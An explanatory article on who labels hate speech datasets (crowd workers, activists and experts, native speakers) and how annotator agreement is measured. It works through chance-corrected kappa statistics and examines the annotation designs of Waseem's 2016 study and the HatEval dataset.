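# Native speakers, crowd workers and experts as annotators of hate speech datasets

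## Annotator pools, label scope and how agreement is measured

A hate speech dataset is a collection of posts or comments that people, called annotators, have labelled, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". Developers use these datasets to train and test detection software, so the annotators' judgements determine what the software learns and how it is scored. Labelling Amharic posts requires reading Amharic, and somebody who learned it abroad may miss a local slur. Even people who understand a post often disagree about whether it is hateful. Dataset makers therefore face a possible trade-off between coverage (the languages, kinds of abuse and points of view that a dataset includes) and reliability (how consistently its annotators apply the labels). Whether wider coverage reduces reliability is an open question, and the field has no standard measure of the trade-off.

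### From posts to labels

The makers of a dataset select posts, have annotators label them, and then combine the labels. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and counted the choices makers had made at each step.

Hate speech is rare, which makes it hard to select posts for annotation. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, put it at under 3% of Twitter posts, so a random sample would waste most of the annotators' time. In 73 of the 135 datasets, the makers searched for keywords or hashtags instead. Others collected posts from particular users or from pages that attract hate, and some add a pre-annotation step, in which people pick out likely abuse before the main labelling. A keyword search finds only the hate that uses the listed words, so annotators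 never see the rest. Rahman and colleagues instead trained classifiers on five older datasets and sampled from the tweets that any classifier scored as probably hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, they found about 15 with none.

Offensive language is any wording likely to insult or shock. Abusive language attacks a person or a group, for whatever reason. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic, religious or sexual minority, and in many legal systems it must also incite hatred against a group that the law protects. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from comments under Maltese news stories. "I'm not your Hun pervert!", from one commenter to another, is an insult but not hate speech. A remark that Malta "has not got the room to keep receiving these people" contains no insulting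 word but still marks migrants as outsiders with no claim to the country's space.

Assimakopoulos and colleagues place such remarks on a scale from unintentional discrimination to conscious discrimination, incitement to hatred and, finally, incitement to violence. Most hate speech laws seem to cover only the two kinds of incitement, but people often use the term for milder remarks too. Two annotators can therefore interpret a comment the same way and label it differently because they draw the line at different points on the scale.

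A dataset's label scope is the range of abuse types, targets and other attributes that its labels distinguish. Wang and colleagues found 34 datasets with a plain yes-or-no label and 54 with a hierarchy, which usually starts with a yes-or-no question and then asks about the type or target of the abuse. Asking annotators several smaller questions may improve agreement on a yes-or-no label, even where they disagree on the finer labels. In the Maltese team's pilot, with 24 people and 15 comments, twelve participants answered yes or no using the definition in Malta's Criminal Code and agreed 76.8% of the time. The other twelve answered a series of questions about the comment's attitude, its target and how it expressed that attitude. They agreed far less on the manner of expression than on the target, but when the researchers derived a yes or no from their answers, agreement was 84.6%. Fifteen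 comments are too few to settle the question, and the second group never gave the yes-or-no label itself.

Majority voting, which keeps the label that most annotators chose, was used to give each post a single gold label in 48 datasets. For 27 datasets, further annotators came from outside the original pool, for example as adjudicators, who set the final label after seeing the others. Disputes were resolved in meetings for eight datasets. Nine datasets leave out posts on which annotators disagreed, which makes the data more consistent by removing the hard cases.

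When three annotators choose between two labels, majority voting always produces a gold label, even if they all choose at random, so having a gold label is not evidence of reliability. A unanimous vote and a two-to-one split also produce the same gold label. If women, or members of the targeted minority, are outnumbered in the pool and see a kind of post differently, they can be outvoted every time, leaving their view out of the published data.

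### Three pools that overlap

The annotator pool is the group of people who label the data. Crowd workers sign up through an open online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. They are usually paid per task and given little training. Expert annotators are chosen for their knowledge of hate speech or experience in labelling it, but who counts as an expert varies between datasets. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) lists datasets labelled by the researchers themselves or by staff of non-governmental organisations that deal with the hate in question, and one whose makers did not specify who their experts were. Native-speaker annotators grew up with the language and know its social setting, whether or not they have expertise in hate speech.

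One person can belong to all three pools, because "crowd worker" describes how someone was recruited, "expert" what they know, and "native speaker" the language they grew up with. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, used only proficient German speakers recruited on Prolific, who are crowd workers and in many cases presumably native speakers too. Some datasets also mix pools. HatEval, a dataset of English and Spanish tweets, uses both a crowd's vote and the labels of two experts, whereas *AfriHate* (2025) relies on native speakers for 15 African languages. Often the published information is not enough to classify the annotators. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets give no information on annotator demographics, and only 32 mention the annotators' language.

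Coverage can mean the languages and dialects in the data, the label scope, or the range of viewpoints among the annotators, and a dataset can do well in one sense and badly in another. A dataset in fifteen languages might have only three annotators per language, all graduates with similar views. An English dataset might have hundreds of annotators with widely varied views but let them label each post only yes or no. A large pool is also not necessarily varied. Wang and colleagues note that crowdsourcing makes demographic diversity easier to get, but that dataset makers who want it still have to check for it.

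Reliability, the consistency with which annotators give the same item the same label, is also different from correctness, because annotators can agree and all be wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare such annotators to witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same false account of an event. For example, annotators from outside a community might all label a post harmless because none of them recognises the slur in it.

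Expert agreement calls for particular caution. Artstein and Poesio point out that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, not because the written instructions are clear, in which case another team with the same instructions could not reproduce the labels. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) adds that a homogeneous group of experts can reach high agreement while amplifying its members' shared biases. An agreement figure is informative only if the annotators worked independently, without settling labels in discussion.

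### What a written definition achieves

Annotators may disagree because they have different ideas of hate speech, so *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2016) tested whether giving them a definition improves agreement. During the European refugee crisis, the researchers collected 13,766 German tweets from early 2016 using hashtags that can be used as insults, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. They removed duplicates, replies, nonsensical tweets and tweets with links or pictures, which left 541. The researchers, who all knew the definitions in the literature, first labelled these themselves, two people to a tweet. Their agreement was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

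They then ran an online survey with 56 internet users. They randomly assigned 25 people to a group that saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct, at the start and again above every tweet, and 31 to a group that saw no definition. For each of 20 tweets, participants said whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80, or about 0.67 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

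The definition affected participants' answers but not their reliability. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. They gave different answers to the hate speech question and the ban question in only 18 of 500 cases, which suggests they may have adjusted their own opinion to fit the definition. The definition could not settle doubtful cases, such as the sentence "the refugees will live off our money", which Ross and colleagues mention. It is a generalisation and probably unfair, but whether it attacks anyone is a matter of judgement.

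Although any two individuals often disagreed, the share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. Averaged over 25 or more people, the judgements hardly depended on the definition. The survey used only 20 tweets, all from hashtags chosen for their hostility, so its alphas are a poor estimate of how reliable hate speech annotation is in general. The comparison between the two groups is sounder, though with so few participants it could have missed a small benefit from providing the definition.

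Longer instructions raise agreement much more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets, on each of which earlier annotators had split two to one. Fleiss' kappa (another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feeling, 0.15 in the group given a short definition and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

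The annotator pool stayed the same, and only the instructions changed. If an expert dataset is more reliable than a crowdsourced one, but the experts also had a longer manual, the difference may not be due to expertise at all. The high agreement also came from annotators setting their own views aside to apply the belief of whoever wrote the detailed guidelines, so their labels no longer record what 20 different people think. Röttger and colleagues think dataset makers should choose openly between surveying people's beliefs, in which case a low kappa is not a defect, and encoding one belief.

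### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. With more annotators, researchers usually calculate the share of pairs that agree. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, and the post scores 0.33.

Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who choose at random between two labels will agree half the time. If each of them calls 95% of posts harmless without reading any, they will agree on 90.5%. Kappa statistics therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

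kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. Its versions differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

- Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. It multiplies the share of items to which one annotator gives a label by the share to which the other gives it, and adds up these products over all labels.
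- Fleiss' kappa is for any number of annotators. It pools everyone's labels, squares the overall share of each label and adds up the squares. Despite the name, as Artstein and Poesio explain, it generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa.
- Free-marginal kappa, in Randolph's version for several annotators, ignores how often people used each label. Chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels.
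- Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement: 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It pools the labels as Fleiss' kappa does and gives almost the same result on simple categories, but it also copes with missing labels and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error than a wide one.

Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 items into two categories and agree on 70. Cohen's kappa is 0.348, the version that pools the two annotators' label frequencies is 0.341, and the free-marginal version, which assumes that both labels are equally likely, is 0.40. Pooling hardly changes the result in this case. The assumption of equally likely labels has a larger effect, which becomes much larger when the data are skewed.

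Suppose annotators label posts as neutral, abusive or hateful, and their observed agreement is 0.75. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at one third, which gives (0.75 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.625. If the annotators used the labels 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time, a fixed-marginal kappa such as Fleiss', which accounts for these shares, sets chance agreement at 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. This gives (0.75 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.26.

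| Statistic | Label shares | Chance agreement | Kappa at 0.75 observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-marginal | any | 0.33 | 0.625 |
| Fixed-marginal | one third each | 0.33 | 0.625 |
| Fixed-marginal | 50, 30, 20% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Fixed-marginal | 80, 10, 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Rahman and colleagues report 72% raw agreement on their tweets but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to skewed label distributions, is 0.58 on the same labels. The researchers attribute the low kappa largely to the skew and warn against comparing kappas across studies.

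Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. When one label dominates, annotators can agree most of the time without telling the categories apart, and kappa then comes close to measuring how often they agree on the rare label. In this field the rare label is usually hate, the one researchers want to detect, so a kappa of 0.16 is a reason for concern about Rahman's data. Comparisons between datasets still need caution, because a keyword search or a pre-annotation step changes the share of hateful posts before annotators start, and that changes the kappa.

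Free-marginal kappa avoids this dependence, but adding labels that nobody uses lowers its estimate of chance agreement and so raises the score. This inflates the scores of datasets with a wide label scope. Free-marginal kappa is also never lower than Fleiss' kappa, because it sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, and the pooled estimate in Fleiss' kappa can't fall below that. The workers whom Röttger and colleagues asked for a personal opinion agreed 73.9% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 but a free-marginal kappa of 0.48.

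The name of the agreement statistic sometimes needs checking. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report Fleiss' kappas of 0.54 and 0.69 for their Maltese pilot and free-marginal kappas of 0.48 and 0.58. With two labels, free-marginal kappa is twice the observed agreement, minus one. That comes to 0.54 and 0.69 here, so the two rows of their table seem to have been swapped. For the African data, *AfriHate* gives free-marginal kappas from 0.46 to 0.81, while *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives Cohen's kappas for several of the same languages, including 0.36 for Somali and 0.71 for Yorùbá.

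Verbal grades do not solve this problem. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many authors still quote, 0.625 counts as "substantial" agreement, but it is below the 0.67 that Krippendorff once suggested as a minimum for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art". Readers therefore cannot rank published kappas until they know which statistic each one is and how often the annotators used each label, because 0.625 and 0.26 may describe the same labels. If a paper also reports the observed agreement, readers can convert one figure into the other with the formula above.

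## Activists and crowd workers on the same tweets: Waseem 2016

Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare because the posts differ as well as the annotators. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, avoided this problem by having activists and crowd workers label the same 6,909 English tweets. The tweets came from a collection of about 130,000 that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had gathered for an earlier dataset. Annotators chose between racism, sexism, neither and both. Waseem added the label "both" because abuse that combines two forms of oppression can differ from either form alone.

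The expert annotators were feminist and anti-racism activists. They applied a set of tests from the earlier dataset and labelled a tweet as racist or sexist if it failed any of them. They could skip a tweet when they were unsure, and marked tweets in other languages as noise. Waseem recruited the crowd workers through CrowdFlower, a commercial platform, without any selection. The crowd workers could not skip tweets and saw only those that the activists had already labelled.

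The activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, so the tweets they found hardest are missing. This probably makes agreement look better than it would on unfiltered tweets. Waseem does not report how many tweets the activists skipped. Crowd workers had to choose a label even when they were unsure, so some of their labels may be guesses.

To protect the activists' privacy, Waseem treated them all as a single annotator. The experiment therefore gives no figure for agreement among experts, although Rahman and colleagues cite it as showing that crowd workers agree less with one another than experts do.

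### Activists as experts

Zeerak Waseem, who now publishes as Zeerak Talat, later helped make the case for activists as annotators. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that a culture defines what is sexist or racist, whereas offence depends on individual feeling, so a statement that relies on a sexist stereotype is sexist even if a particular reader takes no offence. On this view, many disagreements between annotators arise because some recognise prejudice better than others, and that ability depends on lived experience, which guidelines cannot replace. They cite a study in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They conclude that when a minority with the relevant experience disagrees with a majority that lacks it, the two views should not count equally.

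They recommend involving activists or subject specialists at every stage or, if neither are available, recruiting people with lived experience of the abuse in question. Failing that, annotators should be able to say that they lack the experience to judge an item, an option the CrowdFlower workers did not have.

The argument supports choosing annotators by competence, but it does not show that a given activist is competent. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that belonging to a targeted group may not be enough, and that finding annotators who can recognise every instance is probably impossible. Experiencing sexism also does not guarantee that someone will recognise racism, yet the 2016 experiment merged feminist and anti-racism activists. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how annotators' identities affect their labels, keeps identity groups separate for this reason. It uses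 crowd workers, partly because activists are hard to recruit in large numbers.

A small project can recruit some activists as annotators. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), the researchers hired six native speakers of Rioplatense Spanish, the dialect of the region around Buenos Aires and Montevideo. Two were activists in organisations connected with vulnerable groups, and four identified as members of groups that hate speech targets. The researchers had looked for people with a background in the social sciences or humanities who often used social networks, but did not require activism.

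### Agreement and label shares

Kappa was 0.57 among the crowd workers, but only 0.34 between their majority label and the activists' label. Agreement with the activists rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd workers were unanimous. Waseem does not say which version of kappa these are.

If crowd workers had differed from the activists only through random slips, majority voting would have cancelled many of the slips. The majority should then have matched the activists at least as well as the workers matched one another. The lower figure suggests that the workers shared a different idea of what counts as racism or sexism, although inconsistency among the activists could also have lowered it. The label shares point to a difference in threshold:

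| Labels | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Crowd majority | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
| Unanimous crowd | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

Waseem does not report how many individual racism labels matched, but we can calculate an upper limit from this table. Of the 6,909 tweets, the activists labeled about 97 (1.41%) as racist and the crowd majority labeled about 401 (5.80%). Even if the crowd found all 97, about 304 of its racism labels would have no match, so at most a quarter could agree. Counting "both" as racism too gives 146 and 504, which raises the limit only to 29%. For sexism, the counts are about 904 and 1,313, so up to 69% of the crowd's labels could match.

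Most of the crowd's racism labels also came from split votes. The majority label was "neither" for about 4,970 tweets, including all those unanimously labelled "neither". Since "neither" made up 85.15% of the unanimous labels, the crowd was unanimous on at most about 5,840 tweets. At most 0.69% of these, or about 40 tweets, were unanimously labelled "racism", so at least 360 of the 401 majority "racism" labels had a dissenter.

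Rahman and colleagues suggest that the crowd applied more hate labels because untrained workers see a charged word and label the post hateful without considering how the author uses it. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also did not show that the extra labels were mistakes, because that conclusion assumes that the activists were right.

The earlier dataset gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It shares 2,876 tweets with the new one. Waseem and Hovy had labelled these themselves, and one other person had reviewed only the hateful labels. Mean kappa between the earlier labels and those of the new pools, activists included, was 0.14. In the great majority of disagreements, Waseem and Hovy had found hate and the new annotators had not. Only 96 of the shared tweets had hateful labels in the earlier dataset, so raw agreement must have been above 93%, and the low kappa comes from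 disagreement on a small number of tweets. On those tweets, however, people who all knew the subject often disagreed.

### The classifier scores

The experiment is best known for the claim that classifiers trained on expert labels outperform those trained on crowd labels. A classifier that took short sequences of characters as input reached an F1 of 91.24 with the activists' labels and 86.41 with the crowd's. F1 combines precision, the share of items given a label by the classifier that do have that label, with recall, the share of items with that label that the classifier finds.

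Waseem scored each classifier on held-out labels from the group that had labelled its training data, either activists or crowd workers, and never on the other group's labels. The scores therefore measure how well each group's labels can be predicted from the tweets, not whether the labels are correct.

The two tasks also differed in difficulty. The trivial baselines were 77.77 for the activists' labels and 70.84 for the crowd's. A program that always answered "neither" would get these scores if that label made up 84.76% and 79.80% of the data, respectively. The classifier beat its baseline by 13.5 points with the activists' labels and by 15.6 with the crowd's. As a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, however, the gain was larger with the activists' labels, at 61% compared with 53%. The 79.80% conflicts with the 71.94% of "neither" labels in the table of label shares,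 and Waseem does not explain the difference, so the counts worked out above are approximate.

A classifier could even get a high F1 while failing completely to detect racism. Waseem tried eleven kinds of input one at a time, and only two led to any correct answers on the rarer labels in both pools' data: text length and Brown clusters, which group words that occur in similar contexts. Waseem therefore recommended a score that penalises errors on rare labels.

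The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the classifiers predate current language models. A fair comparison of the two annotator pools would need a common test set labelled by neither. Waseem ran the best system on the earlier dataset, but that test did not compare the two sources of training labels. The system matched the previous F1 on a yes-or-no task (70.05 against 69.94) and fell well short when it had to separate racism from sexism (53.43 against 73.89).

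### Sending split items to experts

Because unanimous crowd labels matched the activists' fairly well, Waseem proposed that experts concentrate on tweets on which crowd workers disagree. This would save money and spare experts some exposure to abuse. *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels Using Decision Theoretic Active Learning* (Nguyen, Wallace and Lease, 2015) had already presented a method for combining the two kinds of labels at minimal cost when screening biomedical articles.

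To illustrate the possible saving with invented prices, suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, three crowd workers label each post at $0.05 per label, an expert label costs $1, and the workers disagree on 35% of posts.

| Plan | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 30,000 | 0 | $1,500 |
| One expert per post | 0 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Crowd, then an expert on split posts | 30,000 | 3,500 | $5,000 |

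At these prices, the mixed plan is cheaper than using an expert for every post if the crowd workers disagree on fewer than 85% of posts. The price ratio is invented but plausible. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), 15 crowd workers per item cost two thirds as much as experts on a medical task, so three would have cost about 13% as much as experts, compared with 15% here.

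How often annotators split varies with the task. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers labeled each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not, and they split on 34.1%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a rate of 48.7% in the training data of HateXplain, an English dataset whose crowd workers chose between hateful, offensive and normal. At 48.7%, the mixed plan would cost $6,370.

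Part of the extra cost comes from using separate labels for hateful and offensive posts. In HateXplain's test data, 42.6% of the split posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" votes. With a single label for both, the annotators would have been unanimous on these posts, and no expert would have needed to see them. Adding crowd workers also raises the cost if any dissent counts as a split. If each worker independently departs from the usual answer one time in ten, three workers will split on 27% of posts and five on 41%.

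In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) used this method on 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Three trained annotators, all women, labelled each comment, and an expert decided when they disagreed about whether it was sexist. The annotators earned £16 an hour and the experts £20. If both worked at the same speed, three annotators' labels cost more than twice as much as one expert's, so the method added expert review of disputed comments but saved no money compared with having a single expert label everything. Waseem's proposal saves money only where crowd labels are much cheaper than expert ones.

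Sending split posts to experts does nothing about posts on which the crowd is unanimous and wrong. Waseem's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to about 92% raw agreement, assuming that the activists used each label about as often on the unanimous tweets as on the whole set. The activists would then have rejected about 8% of the unanimous labels. In the budget example, that is 520 of the 6,500 unanimous posts, none of which an expert would see. The rate may be lower elsewhere: an expert matched 96.3% of unanimous labels and 71.8% of split ones in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*

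Such errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. If 200 posts contain a slur that none of the workers knows, all 200 may enter the dataset as harmless. They make up only 2% of the posts, but a classifier trained on the data would learn to label the slur as harmless. Having an expert check a random tenth of the unanimous posts would cost another $650. With an 8% error rate, the expert would find about 52 errors and could estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. Most of the other errors would remain, but the dataset makers could search for any slur the check revealed.

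The method also replaces the crowd's threshold with the expert's on every disputed post. This is an improvement if Cercas Curry and colleagues are right about competence, but in a dataset meant to record the range of opinion, it removes the variation that the makers wanted to keep.

Other methods choose posts for experts without waiting for crowd workers to disagree. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), researchers sent text from medical abstracts to experts according to its predicted difficulty. Training on both expert and crowd labels gave better results than training on either alone. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) replaced the crowd with five copies of one language model, each instructed to judge from a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They propose sending a post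 to a human when the copies give similar reasons but reach different verdicts.

On 1,000 posts, Wawer and Chudziak's method ranked a post that strongly divided human annotators above one that did not 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a measure based only on the votes of copies of one model. They warn that these copies may make the same mistakes. They also designed the method to predict human disagreement, so even a perfect version would miss posts that human annotators unanimously get wrong.

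## HatEval: a crowd vote checked by two experts

Waseem proposed sending experts only the tweets on which crowd workers disagree. In HatEval, by contrast, two experts label every tweet, and the crowd's label matters only when the experts disagree. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) describe in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* how they built the dataset for SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their software on the same data.

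### Tweets and labels

HatEval contains 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish. Of these, 9,091 concern immigrants and 10,509 concern women. The organisers gave teams 15,000 tweets to develop their systems and kept 4,600 for the test.

Most of the tweets date from July to September 2018. The organisers followed the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the past tweets of known haters and searched for keywords. The English keywords included neutral words such as "refugee", insults such as "bitch" and the hashtag #buildthatwall. The Spanish keywords included "perra" ("bitch") and "sudaca", a slur for South Americans. Most of the training tweets about women, unlike the test tweets, came from two earlier competitions on detecting misogyny.

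Each tweet has up to three yes-or-no labels. The first records whether it contains hate speech against women or immigrants. If it does, a second label records whether the target is an individual or a group, and a third records whether the author is aggressive. One English tweet, a joke that the women on the subway should be making sandwiches, is labeled hateful, aimed at a group and not aggressive.

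A tweet that attacks gay men but not women or immigrants counts as "not hateful" under this scheme. *AfriHate* covers a wider set of targets. The second label also adds less information than it seems to, because it largely follows the topic. In the English training data, 94% of the hateful tweets about immigrants attack a group, while 65% of those about women attack an individual. A program using only the topic would get this label right for about 79% of the hateful tweets.

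### How the vote works

The organisers first collected at least three judgements per tweet on Figure Eight, the platform Waseem had used when it was called CrowdFlower. The workers had no training, but they received definitions and examples in English or Spanish. The organisers also set the correct answers for some tweets in advance to test the workers' reliability. The label with the most votes became the crowd's label.

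Two experts then labelled the same tweets. They were native or near-native speakers of British English or Castilian Spanish and had long experience annotating data on the subject. The final label is the majority of three votes, one from the crowd as a whole and one from each expert.

Basile and colleagues write that this "does not erase the contribution of the crowd", but the crowd's label affects the result only when the two experts disagree. It then matches one expert's label and breaks the tie. If the experts agree, their label stands even if every crowd worker chose the opposite one.

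Suppose each expert is right about 90% of tweets, the crowd's label is right 75% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. Both experts are right on 81% of tweets (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1%. They disagree on the remaining 18%. The crowd's label is right for three quarters of those, which adds 13.5%, so 94.5% of the final labels are correct, compared with 90% for a single expert. If the crowd's label were right only half the time, the final labels would also be 90% correct.

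On these assumptions, it makes sense to give the whole crowd one vote. For a majority of three independent workers to be right 75% of the time, each worker must be right about 67% of the time. If the three workers and two experts each had one vote, only 92% of the final labels would be correct.

The weak assumption is that the two experts make mistakes independently. Experts with similar backgrounds may miss the same slur or apply the guidelines too strictly in the same way, and the crowd cannot correct a mistake they both make. The next table keeps each expert's accuracy at 90% and the crowd's at 75%, and changes only how often both experts are wrong together.

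| Both experts wrong | Experts differ | Expert agreement | Final labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 82% | 94.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The more often the two experts make the same mistakes, the more they agree and the worse the labels get, so high agreement between them would not have shown that the method worked.

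Tweets that divide the experts are probably harder than average, so a crowd that is right 75% of the time overall may do worse on these tweets, where its vote decides the label. If it were right on only 60% of them, 91.8% of the final labels would be correct.

Expert labels for every tweet are also expensive. At the invented prices used for Waseem's proposal, $0.05 per crowd label and $1 per expert label, labeling HatEval's 19,600 tweets would cost about $2,940 for the crowd and $39,200 for the experts. If the experts differed on 18% of tweets, a third expert could settle those for $3,528, not much more than the crowd costs. If the experts' errors were independent, this would raise the share of correct labels to 97.2%. The crowd is a cheap tiebreaker only if workers label just the disputed tweets, which would cost about $530.

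### Confidence scores

The only reliability figures that Basile and colleagues give are the platform's average confidence scores, which describe the crowd and not the experts.

| Label | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Individual or group target | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Appen, which bought Figure Eight, explains the calculation in *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*. Each worker has a trust score that reflects their reliability. For each answer, the platform divides the combined trust of the workers who chose it by the combined trust of everyone who responded. The answer with the highest result wins, and that result is its confidence score. In Appen's example, workers with a combined trust of 4.47 out of 7.25 choose the same answer, which gives it a score of 0.62.

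Unlike kappa, the confidence score is not corrected for chance. Suppose three equally trusted workers choose between two labels. The score is 1 if they all agree and 0.67 if they split two to one. Workers who flipped coins would all agree a quarter of the time, so their average score would be 0.75. A confidence score of 0.83 is therefore much less impressive than a kappa of 0.83.

On the same assumptions, the average hate speech score of 0.83 means that the English-language workers were unanimous on about 49% of tweets, for a free-marginal kappa of 0.32. The Spanish score of 0.89 means 67% unanimity and a free-marginal kappa of 0.56. These are rough estimates, because some tweets may have had more than three workers and trust scores vary.

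In both languages, the scores fall sharply from the first label to the finer ones, which suggests that adding labels for target and tone made the crowd less consistent. The size of the fall is hard to interpret. With only two possible answers, the winning one always scores at least 0.5, so the Spanish averages of 0.47 must include a third answer, a blank or something similar. Blanks may come from the order of the questions, since a worker who sees no hate speech has no target or tone to label. If the platform counted those blanks, disagreement on the first question also lowered the scores for the other two.

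The finer labels also differ greatly between the languages. In the test data, 34% of the hateful English tweets about women are labelled "aggressive", compared with 93% of the Spanish ones. The organisers used the same scheme for both languages, but with different tweets and experts, and presumably different workers. The gap could reflect what people wrote or what annotators counted as aggressive, and we can't separate the two without bilingual annotators who labelled tweets in both languages.

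### Yes-or-no labels, ratings and rankings

Some of HatEval's organisers at the University of Turin also tested whether a different kind of question would give better labels. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, had Figure Eight workers label 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways, with at least three workers for each item:

- In the binary scheme, workers said whether a tweet contained hate speech.
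- In the rating scheme, they placed it on a scale from +1 (positive) through 0 (neutral or unclear) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination).
- In best-worst scaling, they saw four tweets at a time and picked the most and the least hateful. Each tweet appeared in four such sets, and its score was the share of times workers picked it as most hateful minus the share of times they picked it as least hateful.

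About 70% of tweets had the maximum confidence score of 1 in the binary scheme, compared with 25% for ratings and 40% for best-worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues rightly warn against comparing these figures directly. The crowd's majority label was "hateful" for about 16% of tweets in the binary scheme. Three workers who each gave that label to a random 16% of tweets would be unanimous about 60% of the time. If they chose ratings at random, with the same spread of answers as the crowd, they would be unanimous nearer 15% of the time. The drop from 70% to 25% therefore exaggerates how much the longer scale reduced consistency and makes the binary labels look more reliable than they were.

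Poletto and colleagues also describe the confidence score as a Fleiss' kappa weighted by trust, but this does not match Appen's formula. Readers who take the description literally could mistake ordinary agreement for agreement well above chance.

Half of the tweets had ratings in the band for negative but polite remarks, 20% in the band for abusive ones and under 3% in the band for open incitement. A yes-or-no label puts most of the negative but polite tweets in the same category as neutral news.

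To compare the schemes as training data, the researchers converted the ratings and rankings to yes or no at several cut-offs and trained the same kind of classifier on each version. They scored it with macro-averaged F1, which gives both labels equal weight. The best results were 0.644 for best-worst scaling, 0.627 for binary labels and 0.594 for ratings, and the researchers recommend best-worst scaling. The cut-offs, however, change how many tweets count as hateful:

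| Scheme and cut-off | Share hateful | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16% | 0.627 |
| Best-worst, 0.5 | 13% | 0.601 |
| Best-worst, 0.25 | 26% | 0.635 |
| Rating, −0.5 | 25% | 0.585 |
| Best-worst, 0 | 45% | 0.644 |

Best-worst scaling got its highest score when almost half of the tweets counted as hateful, which gave the classifier far more hateful examples to learn from. When the hateful share was close to that of the binary scheme, it did slightly worse than the binary labels. It beat ratings when both methods put the share at about a quarter. The experiment therefore supports ranking tweets over rating them, but not over labelling them with a plain yes or no. The scores also have the same weakness as Waseem's, because each classifier was tested on labels from its own scheme.

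Ranking was the slowest and most expensive scheme. Ratings cost about as much as binary labels but took workers twice as long.

### Missing agreement figures

Basile and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with each other, how often they agreed with the crowd, or how often the crowd's vote decided the result. Nobody seems to have published these figures since. Other researchers cannot calculate them from the released training data, because each row contains only a number, the tweet and the final labels. HatEval is therefore weak evidence on whether expert checking improves crowd labels, although Basile and colleagues could have used its design to test this with almost no extra work.

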